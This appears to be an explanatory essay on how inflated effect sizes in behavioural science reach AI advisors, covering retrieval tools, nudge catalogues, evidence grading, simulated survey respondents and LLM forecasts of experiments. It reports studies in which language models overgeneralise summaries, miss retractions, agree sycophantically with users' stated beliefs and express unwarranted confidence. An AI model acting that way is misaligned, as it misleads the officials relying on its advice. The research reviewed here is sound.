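# AI advice drawn from an unreliable behavioural science literature

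## Why published effects are too large, and how AI advisors meet them

Applied behavioural science tests interventions, which are attempts to change what people do, such as a reminder, a payment, or a form that enrols people unless they object. An intervention that changes how a choice looks, without banning options or changing the incentives much, is called a nudge. Governments, health services and companies use the published results to decide what to try, and some of them now ask AI systems to find and interpret those results. A language model used this way, with or without a search tool, is an AI advisor. The published literature it draws on makes interventions look more effective than they are, often by a wide margin.

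Suppose a health service invites 100,000 patients for a flu vaccine each autumn and about 40% come. A manager asks a chatbot how to raise that figure and what increase to expect. Any current model can suggest text reminders, but estimating their effect is harder. A good answer would give the expected increase in patients, with a range, along with the number and size of the trials behind the estimate and whether they took place in clinics or in a university laboratory. It would also allow for unpublished trials that found no effect. The manager will use the estimate to order doses and staff clinics, and may turn down home visits because reminders look nearly as good and cost far less.

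### Three ways to state an effect

The manager thinks in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 45% is five percentage points, but it is also a 12.5% increase, which sounds larger. A careless summary can substitute one figure for the other.

Researchers often prefer to report effects in standard deviations (SD), which allow comparisons between outcomes as different as kilograms lost and dollars saved. They divide the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups by the spread of outcomes among individuals, which gives Cohen's d. For a yes-or-no outcome such as vaccination, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share vaccinated. If 40% of patients normally get vaccinated, the spread is 0.49, so an effect of 0.10 SD is about five percentage points. If only 5% do, the same effect is about two points. An AI advisor therefore needs the starting rate to convert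 a published d into extra vaccinations per hundred patients.

Some papers report an effect as a correlation, r, between being in the treated group and the outcome. With two groups of equal size, the conversion is d = 2r / √(1 − r²), so an r of 0.10 is a d of 0.20 and an r of 0.30 is a d of 0.63. Reading r as if it were d understates the effect by roughly half.

Researchers in this field also use correlations to score forecasts, by measuring how closely predicted effects rise and fall with measured ones across many experiments. This r ignores scale, so forecasts that were all exactly three times too large would still give an r of 1.0.

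### Four causes of error

Publication bias is the best-known reason that published effects are too large. Journals print positive, statistically significant results more readily than null ones, and researchers who know this often don't write up their null results. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper about AI systems that carry out research, measures the damage with the "null result gap", which is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology the gap is 0.56, based on a 92% success rate in the literature and the roughly 36% of 100 studies that the Open Science Collaboration could replicate in 2015. For cancer biology it is about 0.35. These figures are rough, because the 92% describes psychology at large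 while the 36% comes from one sample, and because a replication can fail through bad luck. The paper uses these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and does not present them as typical.

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with the full records of two American nudge units, teams that test nudges for government. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials.

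A study has low statistical power when it is too small to reliably detect the effect being studied. Small studies overestimate and underestimate effects about equally often, so low power alone does not bias the results. Published effects become too large when journals or researchers keep only the high estimates.

Flexible analysis can exaggerate effects within a single study. A researcher can measure several outcomes, drop some participants, or add a control variable, and then report the version that came out significant. Suppose an intervention does nothing and a team checks five unrelated outcomes. The chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the resulting paper may mention only one outcome.

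Statistical models of honest selection do not account for fabrication. In 2012 a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that people declared more miles driven if they signed an insurance form at the top instead of the bottom. Governments like cheap changes of this kind. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in the paper's field experiment, and the journal retracted it. Registering analyses in advance, printing null results and running larger trials would all improve the literature, but none of them reliably catches fabricated data.

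### One reminder, many small trials

Selection and low power inflate published effects most when they occur together. Suppose a reminder truly raises vaccination by 0.10 SD, which is about five percentage points for the health service above. Many teams test it, each with 100 patients who get the reminder and 100 who do not. The standard error, a measure of how far a team's estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(2/100), or about 0.14 SD. An estimate counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.28 SD here.

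The true effect is 0.10 SD. A team that estimates it exactly gets a null result, and a team gets a significant positive result only if chance raises its estimate by at least 0.18 SD. This happens to about one team in ten, and those teams' estimates average about 0.35 SD, more than three times the true effect. If the health service reads only those studies, it will expect 17,000 extra vaccinations and get about 5,000.

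Averaging the published studies does not remove the exaggeration. If 1,000 teams ran the trial, and journals printed every significant positive result and one in ten of the rest, the printed studies would average 0.22 SD, still more than double the true effect. Adding more studies selected in the same way would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Larger trials reduce the problem. With about 1,570 patients in each group, 80% of teams would reach significance, and those teams' estimates would be only about 12% too high on average.

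### How the literature gets into a model

A language model first encounters this literature in its training text, which includes journal papers and the press releases, textbooks and popular books based on them. That text also includes failed replications, retractions and arguments about both. *Dead Science Walking* treats the accessible corpus as making the world look more positive than it is, but that description fits the journals better than it fits a chatbot's training text as a whole. A chatbot may still not mention the criticism when a manager asks about flu reminders without asking about replication.

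Behavioural teams have tried using this stored knowledge directly. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's nudge unit, built a trial tool that applies two of the field's standard checklists, EAST and COM-B, to a problem. The team found that the models were good at listing obvious barriers and solutions but less likely to produce a striking insight.

The second route is retrieval, in which the system searches a database when the question arrives and works from what it finds. *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek, 2025) describes a prototype at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. An official types in a research question, and the tool searches OpenAlex, a large open index of research, removes duplicates and any entry without a title or abstract, and returns a table of relevant papers. These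 filters don't assess study quality, so users have to do that themselves. One tester nonetheless praised the "solid evidence base within minutes". Like any search, the tool also misses trials that nobody wrote up.

### A catalogue of nudges from PubMed

*Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (Chauhan, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system built for this kind of advice. The system is meant to give Agile Nudge+, a platform for designing nudges, a library of "evidence-based" nudges that a language model can base its suggestions on.

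The system starts with about 8.1 million articles in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and a keyword search narrows these to 440,000. It then scores each article on how closely its wording resembles a reference list of behavioural terms, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each listed nudge term in the title or abstract, up to 0.3. About 81,000 articles score above 0.12 and pass to the next stage. Two listed terms add 0.2, so an abstract that mentions "loss aversion" and "choice architecture" passes whatever else it contains. A small language model tuned on scientific text then processes the title, abstract and introduction of each remaining article and classifies about 12,000 as nudge studies.

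For each of these, the model records the type of nudge, the cognitive bias it exploits, the problem behaviour, the target behaviour and a reason for the classification. It does not consider study quality, and the record has no field for the effect size, the number of participants or whether the nudge worked, so a trial in which a reminder failed gets the same kind of entry as one in which it succeeded. In practice, "evidence-based" means that somebody tried the nudge in a study. The instructions also exclude reviews and meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), which makes sense for a list of individual trials but leaves out the documents most likely to contain a correction for publication bias.

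A more basic problem is that many articles in the catalogue don't appear to be nudge studies. An expert checked 197 of the 12,000 selected articles and judged that only 86 (44%) were. One of the mistakes was a protocol for a systematic review, written before there were any results. The model still produced a detailed account of nudges and biases for it. In a stricter setting, the model classified each article seven times and took a majority vote. This misidentified no articles as nudge studies in the test, but it found only 12% of the real ones.

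Chauhan and colleagues warn that misclassified papers could introduce misleading evidence into later systems, and they plan for people to review the output. But a reviewer who wanted to know how large an effect to promise would have to go back to the papers, because the catalogue contains no effect sizes. Linking advice to real articles guards against invented citations, but not against a real article that reports an effect of 0.35 SD when the true effect is 0.10.

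### Summaries that grade their sources

Summarising can add errors to those from searching, because a short paragraph has little room for sample sizes. Policy Atlas, an AI tool from the British innovation foundation Nesta, goes further than most in trying to address this. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, it searches OpenAlex and a database of more than 20 million policy documents, extracts findings, and grades the evidence behind them.

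Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early version of the grading, in which a language model rated each intervention from one to five for evidence and again for impact. The top impact score meant "strong causal evidence", which describes confidence in an effect rather than its size. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that a single star rating from a model was inconsistent and hard for users to interpret. The replacement uses each document's title and abstract to place it in a ranked category, from systematic reviews and meta-analyses at the top to expert opinion at the bottom, and takes points off causal studies with small samples. The best model chose the right category for 76.7% of 90 documents that people had labelled.

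The penalty for small samples directly addresses the mechanism in the worked example. However, a meta-analysis starts with the highest score on the ladder whether or not it corrected for missing studies, so the misleading average of 0.22 SD could earn five stars. Nesta warns that fluent summaries can make weak evidence look more certain than it is. Users may not correct for this. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) reports that people become more confident in decisions they share with an AI when the AI expresses high confidence, even if the AI is wrong.

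Officials already use such tools. By September 2026, roughly 100 people in UK government departments had piloted Policy Atlas, and it had handled more than 1,000 searches. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports 10 pilot users at the Cabinet Office and 40 at the Department of Health and Social Care. A research officer at the health department said the tool saved a lot of time finding evidence but did not reduce the time needed to understand and weigh it. Not everyone has time to do that. In Nesta's earlier interviews, a former adviser to the Prime Minister imagined using such a tool with a meeting two hours away.

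Governments now use AI to synthesise evidence and diagnose behavioural barriers, according to OECD's *Behavioural science*. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, is used in some government and health settings, but NIHR's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) says its reliability remains unknown. NIHR, which funds health research in England, had a team test this by repeating a recent review on physical activity among older, disadvantaged people with Elicit.

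### Asking the model to play the public

The last route hardly involves looking anything up. The user has a model answer as many different people, shows some of these simulated respondents a message, and compares their answers with those of the rest. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 70 American survey experiments containing 476 effects. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85. Bickley reports that in the version since published in *Nature*, the 70 experiments cover almost 120,000 participants. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show whether the simulated effects were the right size, and it concerns survey answers rather than behaviour such as turning up at a clinic.

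Such tests also need human results to compare against. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that many behavioural studies have low power and produce noisy results, and that few of the validation papers it examined dealt with noise or bias in their human benchmark. A simulation could be judged accurate because it closely matched a study that overstated an effect.

Governments are trying this too. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, a tool in which AI personas based on real focus groups react to draft announcements, and tells officers to treat the reactions as hypotheses. The OECD reports that in the United Arab Emirates, simulated participants identified the most effective behavioural messages but often overestimated their effects. With that error, the flu manager would choose the right reminder but order too much vaccine.

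Private consultancies also sell advice in this market, and their validation can be thin. In *The Behavioral Economics Guide 2026* (ed. Samson, 2026), the consultancy BeWay presents Choice Engine, which predicts how different types of people will respond in a given situation. BeWay tested it on six scenarios from two classic studies of the 1970s, one on education as a signal to employers and one on gambles. It recovered the expected pattern in 78% to 100% of runs. Both studies are textbook material that will have appeared many times in a language model's training data, and neither measures the effect of reminders on attendance. BeWay acknowledges that real conditions are messier.

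People who have studied these inflated effects disagree about how AI advisors will handle them. Some think AI advice repeats the bias of the published record and amplifies it by spreading inflated findings faster and in more confident prose. Others, drawing on results like that of Hewitt and colleagues, think models have learned enough about people, and enough of the criticism, to forecast effects without the inflation. A third group thinks an intervention has no single true effect to forecast, so anyone who wants to use it must test it in their own setting. Brookings' *Best practices in nudging* describes reminders about student aid that had no effect when organisations sent them at scale, perhaps because students did not know or trust the sender.

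## The view that AI advice repeats and amplifies the bias

An AI advisor repeats the bias in the literature if it passes on the published effect, so that the flu manager hears 0.35 SD when the true effect is 0.10 SD. It amplifies the bias if the manager ends up expecting more than the published papers support. An advisor can repeat the bias just by reporting the literature accurately, but amplification requires something else in the system that raises the manager's expectations further. *Dead Science Walking* is the fullest attempt to explain what that might be.

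The paper is about AI scientists, systems that search the literature, propose and test hypotheses, and write up the results with little human help. An AI advisor does a shorter version of the same job, so most of the argument also applies to it.

### The null result gap

The argument starts from the null result gap, which for psychology is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Someone who believed every positive claim would be wrong about more than half of all claims in the literature.

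Neither input is well established. The paper assumes the 0.92 without citing a source, although better-documented figures are close. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison by Scheel and colleagues in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. The 0.36 is more of a problem because it comes from a single project that reported in 2015. SCORE, a larger and more recent replication project, found a rate close to 0.49, and using 0.49 instead shrinks the gap to 0.43.

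That gap is still large, but it only reflects whether claims hold up, and an advisor also has to estimate the size of an effect. Suppose a paper reports that reminders raise vaccination by nine percentage points, and a large replication finds a clear increase of two. The claim has held up, so it adds nothing to the gap, but a manager who ordered doses based on the published figure would have far too many.

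### Retrieval, generation and evaluation

*Dead Science Walking* describes three stages at which an AI system could make the gap worse. One is retrieval, when a search tool looks for text that resembles the question. If a manager asks whether text reminders raise flu vaccination, the question closely matches the wording of an abstract reporting that they do. A paper with a null result may describe its methods or its failed effect in different words, and authors often leave negative findings out of the title and abstract, where most search tools look.

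Abstracts may also sound more certain than the papers they come from. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate from 1 to 10 how strongly authors stated their main result in different parts of their articles. In six of eight journals, the discussion section was the most cautious. The social science and humanities journals showed little difference between sections, which weakens the point for much of behavioural science. The point may still apply to reminders, since health journals publish many trials of them and the healthcare journal was among those with bolder abstracts.

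At the generation stage, the model turns what it has found into a readable answer. If the evidence is mixed, the answer may make it look more consistent than it is. In the final stage, evaluation, an AI scientist uses another model to score its drafts and keeps the ones that score well. A tool that ranks interventions also has this stage, but a simple chatbot does not. Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers give higher scores to confident claims. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports an experiment by Li and colleagues, who had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions so that their claims to novelty sounded either more cautious or more assertive. AI reviewers generally scored the cautious versions lower and the assertive versions higher, although the effect varied between models.

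*Dead Science Walking* gives each stage a multiplier (1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for generation and 1.2 for evaluation) and multiplies them to get an amplification index of 2.18. Nobody has measured these numbers in a working system. The paper calls them first-order estimates and justifies them with findings from neighbouring fields, which don't fit very well. The retrieval figure is based partly on a finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. But the null result gap already includes publication bias, so the retrieval figure counts it twice. The evaluation figure is based on findings that AI judges favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first, and neither tendency has much to do with whether a result is positive.

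The paper replies that the exact values don't matter, because even multipliers of 1.1 at every stage would give an index of 1.33. That is true if every stage adds some bias, but the argument needs to establish this. For example, a system that searched for failed replications would have a retrieval multiplier below 1.

The paper also multiplies the gap for psychology by the index and gets 1.22, although a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. A more natural reading of the index is that the whole system makes a positive finding 2.18 times as likely to reach the user as a null one. In a literature that is 92% positive, that raises the positive share the user sees to only 96%, because there were few null results to lose. Among Registered Reports, which are 44% positive, it raises the share to 63%. On this reading, amplification would add little bias to the most biased literatures and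 much more to those that reform has improved.

### Ego depletion and the four failure modes

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so resisting one temptation makes the next one harder to resist. Many published experiments supported it. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues tested it in a large replication across many laboratories, with the analysis registered in advance, and found little support.

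*Dead Science Walking* imagines someone in 2026 asking an AI scientist for interventions that improve self-control. If the search returns the early experiments but misses the replication, the system can write a plausible proposal based on ego depletion, and an automated evaluator can reward it for relevance and supporting citations. The citations are all real, and the summaries may be accurate too. The paper calls this confident rediscovery. An expert would easily spot one such proposal, but there may not be enough experts to check thousands of them.

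The paper describes three more failures, which ego depletion can also illustrate. Ghost evidence accumulation would occur if several AI systems drew on the same early experiments and later systems cited their reports as independent support. In replication laundering, one system makes a claim about ego depletion and another repeats it as confirmation, though nobody has run a new experiment. Confidence miscalibration occurs when a system expresses high confidence in ego depletion even though replications give it little support. This is hard to notice in a single answer because the answer reads like ordinary science.

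Confident rediscovery or miscalibration can affect a manager after one question. The other two failures require AI-written text to enter the literature and then resurface in AI advice, and there is less evidence for them. The paper cites the company GPTZero, which counted 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at a major AI conference. This count shows that unchecked AI-written text enters the literature, but not that it has added support to any false finding. By the paper's own account, the case for replication laundering is structural and not direct.

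Ego depletion is also a fairly easy test. The failed replication was published and became famous, so a current model's training data will include many discussions of it. An intervention whose failed trials were never published, and which nobody has criticised, would be a much harder test.

The argument is most persuasive when it concerns scale. Science corrects itself over months or decades, and an AI system can produce thousands of answers before a correction is made. Models also tend to agree with one another, whereas human consultants make different mistakes. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, asked 41 models what they would recommend for people with various mental health conditions. For a typical condition, the most commonly recommended psychotherapy appeared in 84% of answers, and all 41 models recommended cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety.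 In that case the agreement probably reflects good evidence. Where the evidence is inflated, the same level of agreement would mean that every health service received the same wrong estimate at once.

### Summaries that claim too much

The best direct evidence of amplification concerns the generation stage. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without a qualifier such as "many", put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "the drug reduces pain" is broad, while "the drug reduced pain in the participants" is narrow.

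Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. That number rose to 80 when the researchers told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Across ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the originals, depending on the model and the instructions. Three of the tested systems also summarised full articles that doctors had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the doctors'.

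Claude models did better, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions from 40 of the medical abstracts, twice as many as had originally contained them. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may be partly to blame, because the people who rate models' answers may prefer confident and widely applicable ones.

Some of the examples come close to behavioural advice. One abstract gave the effect of disinformation on people's climate beliefs as −0.16. ChatGPT-4 replaced the number with the claim that disinformation "significantly undermines" those beliefs, so a manager reading the summary could not tell how large the effect was. Another abstract had implications for how governments present information to residents. Claude 2 turned it into a recommendation that officials consider more formal designs.

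But a summary can make a broader claim than the original without making a more positive one. One trial found that caffeinated coffee did not produce significantly more extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as an overgeneralisation, though the result is null. It is also unclear that recommending an action is a fault in an advisor when the user has asked for a recommendation. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study careful but advises readers to treat its conclusions with some caution, noting that its definition of overgeneralisation is very specific. The researchers judged only whether claims went beyond the original, not whether the broader claims were justified. So the 26–73% range, which *Dead Science Walking* uses to support its generation multiplier, doesn't show how much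 more positive the summaries were.

The models tested are also old. The newest dates from early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence, from a test of six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the models, and asked whether anyone had studied the questions before. In their ordinary answers, the models described 43 of the papers they cited as answering a question completely or almost completely, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When asked separately to check the same papers, the models rejected 31 of the 34.

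Zyskind also compared 22 models given the same papers. The more capable models made more accurate judgments when he asked for a plain yes or no, but their ordinary answers differed more from those judgments. The questions concerned novelty, not the effects of interventions, but if the pattern holds for advice, a model could correctly identify its sources as small laboratory studies when asked and still write as if they established what will happen in the manager's clinics.

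Other work suggests that omission is the more likely problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts in appraising papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions in 75 answers, but the models often failed to consider matters such as sample size. An accurate summary without the sample size would pass most tests of faithfulness but omit the best clue that an effect is exaggerated. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the related possibility that models summarising several studies may not detect or adjust for publication bias, which experts learn to do.

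### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retractions offer a cleaner test because nobody disputes whether a journal has withdrawn a paper. *Dead Science Walking* describes a 2025 study in which Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o-mini write 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or concerns. Yao and colleagues found that three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok) drew on 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells when answering questions.

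A model that doesn't mention a retraction might still report it if asked. Thelwall (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* He gave three open models, running without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers and asked whether each had been retracted. All had been, at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. Their answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract, which suggests that they relied only on the text provided. The models wrongly classified a paper as retracted in only 28 of almost 49,000 answers based on titles and abstracts.

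A model that can search the web could look up a paper's status, so the result applies mainly to answers from memory. A model without web access might well recommend moving the signature to the top of a form because of the fabricated insurance data. But retractions can explain very little of the inflation in behavioural science. *Dead Science Walking* estimates that a system citing broadly from a large database would rely on retracted work for only about one in 500 supporting citations. Most exaggerated studies were carried out honestly, and no journal will ever retract them.

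### Fifty psychological myths

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) found that language models accepted fewer popular falsehoods about psychology than people did. They used 50 statements from a well-known book of myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each rated 8% of the statements true, Llama 3.3 rated 22% true and GPT-4o 24%, while the two human figures used for comparison were 51% and 63%. If models simply absorbed whatever their training text repeats most often, they should have accepted the myths at least as often as people did.

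This result counts against a crude version of the view, in which a model repeats the majority opinion of its sources. However, the test was lenient. Every statement was false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would have scored perfectly. All the statements also came from a book written to debunk them. Inflated effect sizes are seldom debunked this way because the underlying claim can still be true. Reminders do raise vaccination rates, for example, but by less than reported.

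The models accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe" and generally fewer when the user claimed to be sceptical. When Koopman and Zuccon gave the models a passage retrieved from a general collection of web pages, they usually accepted fewer myths. Llama 4 stopped accepting any, although Gemini went from 8% to 10%, an increase of one myth. Answers also depended less on how the user had framed the question.

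Finally, they replaced the web page with a passage containing only arguments for the myth. Llama 3.3 now accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. This resembles the ego-depletion example, in which the model would otherwise answer correctly but all the documents it is given support the wrong answer. So although this study looks like the best evidence against amplification, it also contains some of the best evidence that amplification happens, at least when a search returns only one side.

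Similar studies have had mixed results. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to three models, and reported error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper's results for individual statements imply that people were wrong only about 24% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain how it turned the models' replies into percentages.

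In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues studied false beliefs about the brain that are common among teachers. When asked about these myths directly, the models identified them better than people did. Moeller and Spitzer (2025) explain in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* that the models did worse when an everyday teaching question assumed the myth was true. Managers tend to ask this second kind of question. A manager who asks for help designing a programme around ego depletion may get a well-written one that never questions whether ego depletion is real.

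### An audit that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares the effect of an intervention as stated in AI advice with its actual effect. Lee also thinks that models inherit the literature's positive bias, but he says this is still a hypothesis. He proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. He expects them to be too optimistic about the trials that failed, but he has not run the experiment. Other researchers have tested models' numerical forecasts of experiments, but a user who asks for advice may never see a forecast.

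Flathers and colleagues came closest to auditing advice itself. They wrote 19 mental health cases, each in three versions told by a clinician, a relative and the person concerned, and wrote five questions for each version. They put every question to 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers. They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases. Depending on the model, 3% to 14% of recommendations were for treatments that the same model had rated below zero as an initial choice. The answers usually attached conditions that lessened the contradiction. Of 541 answers that mentioned one of three common sedatives for anxiety, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or said that the drug was not a first choice.

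The audit had no answer key, because experts disagree about the right treatment in many of these cases. For behavioural interventions, large field trials provide something closer to one. An auditor could put the flu manager's question to current models in the manager's own words, without mentioning replication, and record the intervention each model recommends, the increase it predicts and any warnings. A model would be repeating the bias if its prediction was close to the average increase reported in journals, amplifying it if the prediction was higher, and correcting for it if the prediction was close to the result of the large trials. The auditor should run every question with and without search, because one-sided passages easily swayed most models in the myths study, and should favour trials whose results came out after the models' training ended.

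Nobody appears to have published an audit like this for behavioural advice. One difficulty is that many answers may contain no number. An advisor that calls reminders "highly effective" could still lead the manager to order 17,000 extra doses, so the auditor would have to find out how large an increase people expect from those words.

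## The view that models can forecast effects without the inflation

Several teams have run the numerical part of such an audit by having models predict the results of experiments and comparing the predictions with the actual results. Some of their findings support a more hopeful view, that a capable model can forecast an intervention's effect more accurately than the published literature reports it. In the best-known test, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 answer surveys while playing the roles of many different Americans. The final version of the paper, with Ashwini Ashokkumar as first author, came out in *Nature* in 2026 and covers 469 effects from 70 survey experiments.

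GPT-4 ranked these effects about as well as a pooled group of human forecasters. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this. The working paper reports a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, slightly above the 0.85 for the whole archive. But Bickley points out that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large trials that each compare many interventions. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the results there, though about as strongly as those of pooled experts.

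GPT-4 seems to have added inflation of its own, since a poor benchmark probably doesn't explain the doubling. The 70 experiments used nationally representative samples and analyses registered in advance, so their results should be much less exaggerated than those in a typical journal article.

### Right order, wrong size

Because a correlation ignores scale, researchers also plot the measured effects against their forecasts and fit a straight line. The slope of that line is how much the measured effect rises, on average, for each one-unit rise in the forecast. With a slope of 1, a forecast that is 0.20 SD higher goes with a measured effect that is 0.20 SD higher. With a slope of 0.5, the measured effect is only 0.10 SD higher.

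The slope equals the correlation, r, multiplied by the spread of the measured effects and divided by the spread of the forecasts. Forecasts with an r of 0.85 and twice the spread of the measured effects have a slope of 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.43. Forecasts with the same r and half the spread of the measured effects have a slope of 1.7, which means they vary too little. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these two sets of forecasts.

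*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with an AI-generated credibility label. Three models then gave ratings in the role of the same people. Across 63 combinations of headline, label and political group, the changes in GPT-5.2's ratings correlated with the changes in the human ratings at 0.86, and those of Gemma 2, a smaller Google model, at 0.85. GPT-5.2's changes were close in size to the human changes, while Gemma 2's were smaller.

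The third model, a very small version of Meta's Llama, overstated the label's effect. In people, the label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings, equivalent to an effect of roughly 0.11 SD. The effect was about 0.09 SD for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 SD for Gemma, but 0.90 SD for Llama, about eight times the human effect. All three models got the direction right.

Several things could make simulated people too responsive. A simulated respondent takes in the whole of every message, whereas real people skim and forget. Simulated respondents may also give more similar answers than real people do, and that smaller spread would inflate Cohen's d even if the average shift were right.

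The manager can't correct the predictions by halving them all, because the exaggeration isn't always twofold and simulations can also produce effects where people show none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reviews a simulation by Cui and colleagues of 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model. Halving those results would still leave an effect where people showed none. Some of the human nulls may have been real effects that the original studies were too small to detect, but it would be surprising if most of them were.

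Cui and colleagues' models overestimated effect sizes too. The original experiments came from the ordinary published literature, so the models' estimates were probably even further from the truth than the comparison with those experiments indicates. This is amplification as the previous view describes it, but it comes from role-play rather than from a search that misses null results.

### Asking for the effect directly

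The alternative to role-play is to describe the experiment and ask the model what effect it will have. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested this on one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the averaged forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts. At least on this experiment, forecasts went from nearly useless to as good as the experts' in one model generation, so results from old models are a poor guide to new ones.

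Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) ran a larger test, on behaviour rather than surveys, in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*. They collected 276 papers reporting field experiments, mostly from leading economics journals, and extracted 1,261 conclusions. For each one, a GPT model was given the experiment's setting and had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that the two things were unrelated. It chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, and it had particular trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The trouble with social norms matters here because many nudges work by telling people what their neighbours do.

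Chen and colleagues tested only whether models could predict the direction of an effect. They removed numbers from the conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A forecaster who believed every published claim would do well on this test, because published experiments usually find the effect that researchers predicted. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that reproduces the inflation from one that corrects for it.

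### Forecasts from trial registrations

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides the best evidence for the hopeful view. Economists often register a trial before running it, describing who will take part, what each group will receive and which outcomes they will measure. Some also publish a detailed analysis plan. Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, looked for registered studies whose results first became public in 2026 and gave models the descriptions without the results.

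Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registrations, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model saw the finished papers. One question asked by how many percentage points a group of pricing treatments would change the chance that a shop visitor bought something. The reported results were then extracted and matched to the questions, and both were converted to standard deviations. After quality checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. All but two of the papers used some form of randomisation.

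Each forecasting model was given the registration and the questions, without web access or other tools, and returned an expected effect and a range. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after the knowledge cutoff stated by its developer. For Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

The topics range from ones close to the manager's problem, such as encouraging students to enrol in summer courses or helping people keep taking HIV medication, to distant ones, such as opinions about breaking up large firms. So the result concerns applied economics in general, of which reminders and defaults are only a part.

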